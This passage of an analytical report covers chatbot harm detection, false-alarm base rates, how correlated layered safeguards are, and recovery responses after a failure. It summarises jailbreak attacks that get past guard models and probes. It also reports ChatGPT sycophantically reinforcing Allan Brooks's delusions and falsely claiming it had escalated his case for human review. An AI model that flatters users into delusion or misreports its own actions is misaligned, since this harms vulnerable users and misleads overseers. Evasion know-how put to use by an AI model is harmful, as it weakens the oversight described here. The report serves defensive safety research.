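Park and colleagues built GAUGE to detect harm like that in the teenager's case. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. GAUGE takes the probabilities of words listed in a dictionary of emotions and averages them over the reply. It compares the resulting pattern with one learned from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. The closer the match to the harmful pattern, the higher the risk score. Because the model already calculates these probabilities, GAUGE adds only 2–3% to the running time.

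On a test set of dialogues where the harm depends mostly on context, GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.51 for HateBERT, a detector of abusive language. GAUGE did better than the standard guards, but its signal was still weak. The F1 scores were closer, at 0.64 for GAUGE and 0.63 for HateBERT, even though HateBERT ranked the dialogues barely better than chance.

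The results on MinorBench, a set of prompts that are unsuitable for children, look much stronger. Only 18 of 299 harmful prompts (6%) got past GAUGE, while 291 (97%) got past Llama Guard 3. But Park and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test, and a detector that flagged everything would also let no harmful prompts through.

False alarms are a particular danger here because a caring reply can resemble a harmful one. Park and colleagues give the example of a chatbot telling a user that it understands why they feel hopeless. This reply may raise the score because the likely words are sad. Blocking such replies could leave a distressed user with a colder chatbot.

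Park and colleagues describe the problem as conversational escalation, but GAUGE's score covers only the tokens of a single reply, so an operator would have to compare scores across turns to detect a trend. Repetition may be informative even when each score is weak. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month. It reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages.

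### How many flags are correct?

In the earlier example of a service with a million messages a day, a 1% false alarm rate left only about one flag in a hundred correct. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the same proportion as in that example, and a classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it raises 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

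| Harmful conversations detected | False alarm rate | Correct flags per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the share of correct flags almost sixfold, while catching nearly all the harmful conversations hardly changes it. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of queries, so if one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of its flags could be correct.

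False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% in 50 messages (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and 18% in 200. If every conversation had 50 messages, one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, and the classifier caught 90% of the harmful ones, only about one flagged conversation in 540 would be harmful. Keeping the false alarm rate at 0.1% per conversation would require a rate of about one in 50,000 per message.

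False alarms cluster in certain conversations. A nurse who asks about drug doses may trigger the classifier ten times in one conversation, while a user who asks about gardening never does. This clustering reduces the number of conversations flagged at a given error rate per message. If that rate is 0.1%, the share of 50-turn conversations flagged lies between 0.1%, if the errors always occur together, and 5%, if they are independent.

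A conversation-level classifier can avoid this accumulation of false alarms by giving one verdict at the end, but that is too late to interrupt a failure. If it gives a new verdict after every turn, each verdict is another chance for a false alarm, although the classifier will often repeat the same mistake because successive verdicts are based on mostly the same text.

Anthropic has used end-of-turn verdicts since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the conversation after each of its responses. Claude has just processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few more tokens. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates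 are measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, so they don't account for harm that both systems missed.

If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a 1% false alarm rate would make more than 99% of the resulting flags wrong. That makes a flag a poor reason to block anyone automatically, but flags can still help reviewers decide where to look. Each assessment includes a priority score, and an operator can also combine flags from the same account. At these rates, a harmless account with 100 conversations in a day would collect about one flag, while an equally active account devoted to misuse would collect about 78. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more false alarms on the harmless account would be less than one in a million.

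Combining conversations can also expose misuse that no single one reveals. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic released a test version of a tool for this in November. The tool is for business customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep. It helps them find misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in their own cloud. But errors cluster by account just as they do by conversation. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could trigger dozens of false alarms a day for the same harmless reason, so counting flags can't replace examining the conversations.

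## Do layered safeguards fail independently?

A chatbot service usually runs several safeguards at once, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The usual argument for this multiplies their miss rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, the other nine add nothing to the first, and the risk is still 10%.

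### The formula for two layers

When two layers check the same input, the rate at which both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the layers miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same inputs. For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09, which gives these results:

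| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The last column matters most for recovery, because a recovery layer is needed only when prevention has failed. With a correlation of 0.5, a layer that catches 90% of all harmful answers catches only 45% of the ones that reach it. Correlated layers can still be worth having, since this one cuts failures almost in half, but multiplying failure rates greatly overstates their value.

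### Why separate work leads to shared mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In 1984 they ran each version on a million test cases.

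Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. Around half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

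*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 explanation of why programs can fail on the same input. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the next program may fail too.

Two safeguards can fail together more often than their individual miss rates suggest, because some attacks are harder for both to catch. Suppose one attack in five is hard, and each safeguard misses half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% of all attacks. Even if their misses on hard attacks are independent, both will miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 5% of all attacks instead of the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. In general, the joint miss rate in this model is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance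 in miss rate across attacks, here 0.01 + 0.04.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If the two safeguards in the example each had trouble with a separate fifth of the attacks, they would never miss the same attack.

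Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't assume any particular level of dependence and have to measure it. They also point out that redundancy helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

### Seven safeguards around two old models

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, made this measurement for language models. Their targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to today's commercial systems. They put seven safeguards around each:

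- two filters that look for unusual text
- a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters
- two linear probes, one reading activations from an early layer of the target model and one from a middle layer
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote

The test used 100 harmful requests, each as a single-turn jailbreak, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it three times. They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

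- **Shared requests:** if an attacker works on each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests get through?
- **Shared prompts:** if both safeguards receive exactly the same prompt, do they both miss it? This is the quantity in the formula.
- **The assembled stack:** how much gets through when the attacker faces all the safeguards together?

Two safeguards can fail on the same request without failing on the same wording. An attacker can use a different wording to get past each one, even if each safeguard would have caught the wording that got past the other.

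An attack tends to succeed on the same easy requests every time, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a control for the effect of shared requests. They ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, and successes in pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Attack successes against two safeguards would have to correlate more strongly than that to show that the safeguards share a weakness.

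The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five were above the control, by 0.026 at most. The margin of error for a typical pair was about 0.17 in either direction, and the control ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on the runs compared. The experiment therefore couldn't show that any of these pairs was more or less correlated than the control. The correlations were well above 0, so the safeguards did not fail independently, but most of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded so rarely that the control was too unstable to use.

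Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, mostly because the two miss rates were far apart. The low values are therefore weak evidence that the safeguards fail independently. The guard missed 3% of the requests, while most of the other safeguards missed over 70%. With a gap that large, the correlation can't rise much above 0.1, even if the other safeguard misses everything that the guard misses.

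The results for shared prompts also need careful interpretation. One text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts.

### Why the assembled stack did worse than expected

Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of the requests to Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this with a 47% estimate based on testing each safeguard separately, which counted a request as getting through only if it got past every one. On Llama-2, the measured figure was 6.3% and the estimate was 1.3%.

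Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions, since some safeguards change what the next one receives. Chance probably contributes too. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on unprotected Vicuna, so it sometimes failed by chance, and the estimate counts a request as blocked if any one of six separate attacks failed. By the same formula, two attacks on the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, as if two nonexistent safeguards had stopped a tenth of the successful attacks.

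The best of the six safeguards let through 65% by itself, and adding the other five lowered that by only 7 percentage points. Layering increased refusals of harmless prompts much more. All seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100, compared with 8 for Vicuna alone. In 23 of those 83 cases, no safeguard had refused the prompt by itself.

Most of the protection came from the guard model, which cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But that attack was an automated search whose prompts the guard could recognise as jailbreaks. When a language model wrote the prompts instead, 19% got past the guard, even though this attacker tried about a thirtieth as many. The guard made little difference to this second attack, which succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards at all. An operator who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the guard.

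Other researchers, whom Alotaibi and Ahmed cite, have beaten a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

### Does a different kind of safeguard help?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found much less correlation between safeguards that work in different ways. The study concerns gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries it out. One gate consisted of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text. The others were language models acting as judges, including several versions of Claude.

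Yang tested the gates on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One judge missed 59 of them, or 10.5%. The table shows how two other gates performed when paired with that judge.

| Second gate | Its own miss rate | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | First judge's misses that it caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 30 of 59 |
| Fixed rules | 13.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 52 of 59 |

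The rules were less accurate than the second judge but much more useful as a backup. Choosing a judge from a different company helped little. A DeepSeek model shared about as many misses with the other companies' judges as judges from the same company shared with each other.

Improving a gate doesn't necessarily improve the stack either. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' own miss rate by about a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

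The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they didn't cover well. On another research team's collection, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang detected no correlation in the main data but did not establish independence. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them.

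Dung and Mai also ask whether methods for making the model itself safe fail independently. They judge whether each of seven methods would fail under each of seven conditions, such as the model only pretending to share its developers' goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shares almost all of its failure conditions with two related methods, one in which an AI rates the answers and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.

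By contrast, they found only one failure condition shared by debate, where models argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes patterns in a model's activations. These are theoretical judgments about future, highly capable systems, but they are consistent with Yang's finding that a second safeguard of the same kind adds less protection than its own success rate suggests.

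### What a recovery layer shares with the safeguard that failed

Programs often contain defensive code that checks for errors in the rest of the software. Littlewood and colleagues note that the value of this code depends on how often it fails at the same time as the code it protects. When a chatbot has begun or finished a harmful answer, the safeguard that failed is usually refusal training.

The recovery block was an early form of rollback. The system runs one version of a program and tests its output. If the output fails the test, the system returns to its earlier state and tries a different version. In a 1985 experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a two-version recovery block masked about 70% of the first version's failures.

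Rerunning the same program on a slightly different input is less dependable. Ammann and Knight found that the failure recurred from 0% to 99% of the time, depending on the fault. CARE's simplest option, which rolled back the same chatbot's output and let it write again, removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers.

Of the safeguards, self-correction has the most in common with a model's refusal training, because both rely on the same parameters and the attacker's prompt is still in the context. It can still work well on ordinary harmful requests. In Sel and colleagues' experiment, it removed about 17 of every 18 harmful answers that the trained model would otherwise have given. But in Zhang, Chi and colleagues' tests, Llama reset far less often when an attacker was trying to suppress resets. Self-correction seems more likely to fail together with refusal training when an attack is still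 influencing the model than when the model has made a mistake without being attacked.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's data allow a direct comparison of the target model's own refusals with probes and a separate guard model. Unprotected Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 588 of the 800 attack prompts, so its refusal training had failed in those cases.

| Detector | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Harmful answers prevented, out of about 588 |
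|---|---|---|
| First text filter | 0 | 0 |
| Second text filter | 7 | about 6 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 0 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | about 19 |
| Guard model | 786 | about 577 |

The middle-layer probe had blocked 89% of harmful requests in their plain form. The attack changed the model's activations enough that the probe scored nearly all of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

A detector with a high block rate can still add little protection if it mostly blocks prompts the model would refuse anyway. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but adding it hardly changed which prompts succeeded, because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of the blocked ones. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but they included many more that would otherwise have succeeded.

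These probes read the prompt before the model answered. A probe that reads the model's state during the answer may share fewer failures with refusal training, since the one in *Any-Depth Alignment* stopped nearly all prefilled harmful answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe and a separate classifier also did better together than either alone.

A separate guard model has its own parameters, and in the table it prevented about 98% of the harmful answers. That figure depends on the attack, as the language model's prompts showed. Innocent-sounding wording that misleads the chatbot can also mislead a guard that reads the same conversation. Yang's results suggest that buying the guard from another company won't solve this, although Yang compared judges with each other, not with a chatbot's refusals.

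A human reviewer's judgment probably has the least in common with refusal training. But reviewers often see only what monitoring software has flagged, so they miss any harmful answer the software misses. Companies can reduce this dependence by having people check a random sample of unflagged conversations or by letting users report problems.

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested human review as a layer of the stack, but Yang's results show how much can depend on it. One judge, which often referred actions to a person instead of deciding, missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if every referral counts as caught and 9.8% if none does.

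Alotaibi and Ahmed also had one person relabel 618 model answers, most chosen because they were hard for the automated grader to judge. The person labeled 152 answers harmful that automated grading had labeled harmless, and 60 harmless that it had labeled harmful. This suggests that a person can catch some of what software misses, but the person was one of the two researchers and not working under the time pressure of a live service.

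Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend choosing layers that are each especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, which they call tailored diversity. For recovery, this means training and testing a layer on real failures of the prevention layer instead of on harmful text in general. *Self-ReSET* already does this for a model's reasoning by having the model practise on its own recent mistakes.

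A company could do the same with an output monitor. It would collect attacks that got past refusal training, set some aside for testing, and choose the monitor that caught the most of the set-aside attacks. It would then need to attack the whole system, and repeat the process whenever it retrained the chatbot, because the new version would fail on different attacks.

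## What should the system do once it has detected a failure?

Detecting a failure helps only if a response follows. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation lasted over 300 hours, and he stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

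### What OpenAI could have detected

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed part of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT using several classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025, two months before Brooks's spiral. According to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism adds that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

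These results show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem, but not that the tools were running on Brooks's conversation or that anyone at OpenAI received a flag. OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step and had not committed to using them in practice. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could mean that flags weren't passed on or that nobody had switched the classifiers on. That summer, OpenAI admitted that the model behind ChatGPT had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion and said it was developing better tools to detect distress, so its live detection was probably incomplete in May.

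Before using such a classifier live, an operator would also need to know how often it flags ordinary conversations. For example, a chatbot helping someone whose homework is correct will agree with nearly everything they write, which the classifier could mistake for a failure.

OpenAI did receive warnings from people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that its leaders got a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from users who believed ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. When Brooks realised what had happened to him, he tried to report it through ChatGPT, which told him that it had escalated the conversation and marked it for human review. It had done neither, and Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether other software has flagged a conversation.

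Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing a severe psychological impact and offering the full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, a second reply gave general advice about chatbots' mistakes. A third attempt was no more successful. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and hiring enough support staff who can recognise a serious report.

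### How wrong flags limit the choice of response

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 700 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Per million users, a hypothetical classifier that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 630 correct flags and about 9,990 false alarms, or about 16 for each correct flag.

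If *p* is the share of flags that are correct, an automatic response does more good than harm when

*p* × benefit to a correctly flagged user > (1 − *p*) × harm to a wrongly flagged one

Here *p* is about 6%, so the benefit must be at least 16 times the harm. Showing a helpline number could easily meet that condition, but closing the account would not. An operator can still use severe responses if it first collects more evidence, for example by having a person read the conversation.

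The table lists ten possible responses. An operator can combine several of them.

| Response | What it repairs | What it leaves | Harm to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | Prevents further harmful text in that answer | Everything the user has already read | Loses a legitimate answer |
| Retract the answer | Removes harmful text from the screen | The user's memory or copy of it | Useful text disappears |
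| Generate a new answer | Gives the user a safer answer | The same model and prompt, which may fail again | Waits longer, perhaps for a worse answer |
| Correct the answer openly | Contradicts a false or harmful claim | Dangerous information already given | The chatbot disowns something true |
| Remove unsafe text from the context | Takes away a bad example the model might follow | The user's memory of the exchange | The model loses track of the discussion |
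| Hand over to another model | Brings in better judgement or removes a dangerous ability | The conversation history, which the new model also reads | Gets a slower, weaker or less friendly model |
| Show crisis help | Points the user to people who can help | The chatbot's own replies | Sees an unnecessary notice |
| End the conversation | Stops the harm from building up there | The user's freedom to start another | Loses a long conversation and may feel rejected |
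| Send to human review | Adds judgement that software lacks | Harm that occurs while the case waits | A stranger reads private messages |
| Restrict the account | Stops misuse through that account | Other accounts and other chatbots | Loses a service and perhaps stored work |

### Repairing the answer

Stopping the answer is usually the best immediate response to dangerous technical information, because every further sentence may add to the harm. But this can also block legitimate requests. Mike Loukides, who writes about technology trends, had used Claude for months to summarise each day's technology news. One day his tool stopped working because Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged the request as possible cybersecurity work. The error message included the reason, so he knew the fault was not in his tool.

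Stopping the reply is less suitable when the user is in danger. If someone has just disclosed suicidal thoughts and the reply breaks off, they are spared further harmful text but get no help. The system could have the model write another answer, but in CARE, simply retrying helped little.

An open correction is the only one of these responses that directly addresses what the user now believes, so it is particularly important when the failure involves a delusion. If a model has given flawed instructions for something harmful, however, explaining the flaw would improve the instructions, so the model should withdraw them without saying what was wrong.

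The correction also has to be true. ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported itself looked like a correction, but it gave Brooks a reason to believe that OpenAI was already dealing with the problem.

A good correction would also be harmless to a user the classifier flagged by mistake. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and plans to drive around the clock. In August 2025 it was working on an update to make ChatGPT explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. That is sound advice whether the user is manic or joking. Telling the user they were delusional would do much more damage if the classifier was wrong.

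Even a good correction can come too late. Nolan describes a man with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his delusions and anger. Its safety filters then activated and it urged him to seek help, which counts as recovery under the definition used in earlier sections. Later that day he reportedly charged at police with a knife, and they shot him dead.

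### Keeping or removing the unsafe text

After a failure, the operator also has to decide whether to keep the unsafe reply in the model's context. Keeping it can help within a single answer. Models trained in backtracking still have the discarded draft in context while they write the replacement, and CARE worked best when the model saw its flagged text and criticised it. Over many turns, keeping the unsafe reply may make the model more likely to comply with further harmful requests, because it tends to follow its own earlier example.

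The difference may depend on what immediately follows the unsafe text. In backtracking and CARE, a rejection follows, so the context contains both the mistake and its correction. In an ordinary conversation, the user replies next, often treating the unsafe reply as acceptable and building on it. If this explanation is right, an unsafe reply followed by a clear correction should do less harm to later turns than an unchallenged one.

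Removing the reply from the model's context would stop the model from copying it, but the user would still remember it. If the user asked why the chatbot had said the street lamp was sending messages, the model could no longer see that reply and might deny having said it. A user who already suspects a conspiracy could see the denial as a cover-up.

A compromise would be to replace the unsafe reply with a short note that the assistant wrongly endorsed the belief and later withdrew the endorsement. The model would then have a record of what happened, but not several paragraphs of its own encouragement to continue from. If the reply gave dangerous instructions, the note could mention this without repeating them.

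ChatGPT's safety summaries are similar, but they record signs of risk from earlier conversations rather than the model's mistakes. A specially trained model writes these short notes, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

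In tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within single long conversations, where the summaries matter less and other training changes contributed, the improvements were 50% and 16%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

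Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect the user for longer than a single false alarm, because a note that wrongly recorded suicidal intent could make ChatGPT more guarded in later conversations, and the user might not know why. In ordinary chats, though, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

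### Handing over to another model

OpenAI and Anthropic both move some flagged requests to another model, but for different reasons. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations showing acute distress would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. These users need better judgement from the model, and in OpenAI's tests reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic sends blocked cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8, because the danger lies in what the stronger model can do, and tells the user about the switch.

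OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that responses falling short of OpenAI's standards dropped by 65–80% after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. That drop came from retraining the model, so it doesn't measure how much the re-routing helped.

When a conversation is handed over to a new model, that model normally receives the same history as the old one, including the unsafe replies. Anthropic's prefilling test, in which newer models continued older models' conversations, is therefore a good test of a handover. In that test, Opus 4.5 did much better on mental health struggles than on sycophancy. So a handover looks promising for a user in acute distress but much less so for someone like Brooks, unless the operator also edits the history or instructs the new model to challenge it.

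Handing a conversation to another model harms a wrongly flagged user less than blocking it, since they still get an answer. But a programmer may get a worse answer, and someone attached to a particular model may experience the change as a loss.

### Bringing in other people

A system can show a crisis notice even if the chatbot behaves badly. On Claude's website, a classifier checks active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and triggers a banner with ways to reach a trained professional or a local helpline. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, but a novelist can easily ignore a banner, so Anthropic can show one on weaker evidence than it would need for a block.

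The banner appears beside the conversation and doesn't correct the model's reply. It also covers only one kind of crisis, so a user whose delusion concerned mathematics might never trigger it.

OpenAI added a stronger option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how adults can nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert:

1. The nominated person must accept the role within a week.
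2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It says that self-harm came up but includes no details of the chat.

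OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing. A mistaken alert could frighten a relative and embarrass the user, but human review makes that less likely, and the feature is optional. The review takes time, so it helps that ChatGPT encourages the user to contact the person who would be alerted before the review is finished.

The number of cases limits what reviewers can do. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. Spending ten minutes on each case would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time reviewers. A service with hundreds of millions of users would need thousands of reviewers for this one kind of harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up. Software therefore has to choose which cases reviewers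 see first.

OpenAI's reviewers can also refer a case to the police when a user appears to pose an imminent threat of violence to others. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A wrong referral could bring armed officers to the home of someone who had written a violent story.

### Ending a conversation or closing an account

Anthropic lets Claude end conversations, mainly as a precaution in case the model's welfare matters. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says Claude should do this only after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. Claude should not do it when someone may be about to harm themselves or others.

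Ending the conversation is a weak defence against jailbreaks, because users can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing protects people from losing a long and valuable conversation, but it also preserves any unsafe replies that came before the edited message. To make ending the conversation work as a recovery measure, an operator would have to prevent users from returning to any point after the first unsafe reply.

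A new conversation could help a user in a delusional spiral, because the model would no longer have weeks of its own encouraging replies in its context. Nolan reports that Adler wants companies to nudge users towards shorter sessions and fresh chats. A nudge is less likely to make a vulnerable person feel abandoned than cutting them off, but it relies on the user's cooperation.

A break may also change little if the chatbot later returns to the same subject. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who nearly died after weeks of religious delusions. He returned to ChatGPT within days of waking up in hospital, and he alleges that it tried to draw him back in. No court has tested that claim yet, but it shows why operators should check whether a recovery lasts into later conversations.

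Closing an account is more drastic and suits repeated, deliberate misuse better than distress. Anthropic also uses it to enforce its minimum age of 18. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and the company disables it only after confirming that the user is under 18. Confirmation matters because a teacher quoting a pupil could trigger the same flag.

### Choosing a recovery action by its consequences

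Most of the responses above follow fixed rules, such as showing a banner when a classifier detects suicidal thoughts. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail to choose its response by predicting what would happen next. They studied AI agents, for which refusal can be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail merely blocks its next command, the car will crash.

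The method comes from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft within safe limits. It begins with a margin, ℓ, which measures how far the system is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

The safety value is the best margin that the system can still guarantee at its worst future moment:

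*V* = max over strategies ( min over future times ( ℓ ) )

For each strategy, the calculation finds the moment when the system comes closest to failure. It then picks the strategy that keeps the system furthest from failure at that moment. If *V* is negative, the system will fail whatever it does from now on; otherwise, at least one safe course remains.

The guardrail calculates a similar value, *Q*, for each action the agent proposes. *Q* is the value if the agent takes that action now and the guardrail then keeps the system as safe as it can. If *Q* is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail replaces it with the action that has the highest *Q*. The agent therefore keeps control until its next step would make failure unavoidable.

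Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with three items at $20, one at $15 and one at $10, which total $85. It can remove two items before checkout, and only the total at checkout counts. The agent proposes to remove the $10 item. That lowers the total to $75, but the one remaining removal can only bring it down to $55, so *Q* is −5 and the guardrail intervenes. Removing a $20 item first makes a final total of $45 possible, so its *Q* is 5, and the guardrail chooses that action instead.

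Calculating these values exactly is impossible in most real settings, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate them by reinforcement learning in simulators. The trained guardrail, ReGuard, works from written descriptions of the situation and doesn't need access to the parameters of the agent it protects.

### The driving and shopping tests

In the driving test, a simulated car had to get past obstacles to reach a goal. The table shows the results when each system chose every action. The general-purpose models had no training for the task. The guardrail in the first row received the car's exact position instead of a description.

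| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It correctly identified 99% of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56% of those from which it could not. A guardrail that mistakes unrecoverable actions for recoverable ones intervenes too late.

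The researchers then had ReGuard protect other language models, intervening only when necessary. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of Llama Guard that stopped the car if it predicted that the next action would cause an immediate crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it stopped the car. It did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal.

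Adding a separate recovery system to a monitor that looked only one step ahead barely helped, even when the recovery system could drive well by itself. By the time the monitor raised a flag, there was often no safe course left. ReGuard did better because it had learned detection and recovery together, and it flagged problems while its own recovery actions could still work. This suggests that a chatbot monitor's threshold should depend on the response it triggers. A helpline banner needs an earlier flag than a block does, because the user has to read the banner and act on it.

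The shopping test used eight starting carts with a $50 budget. ReGuard kept seven of them within budget, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also managed seven without any special training, so this test provides little evidence for the method.

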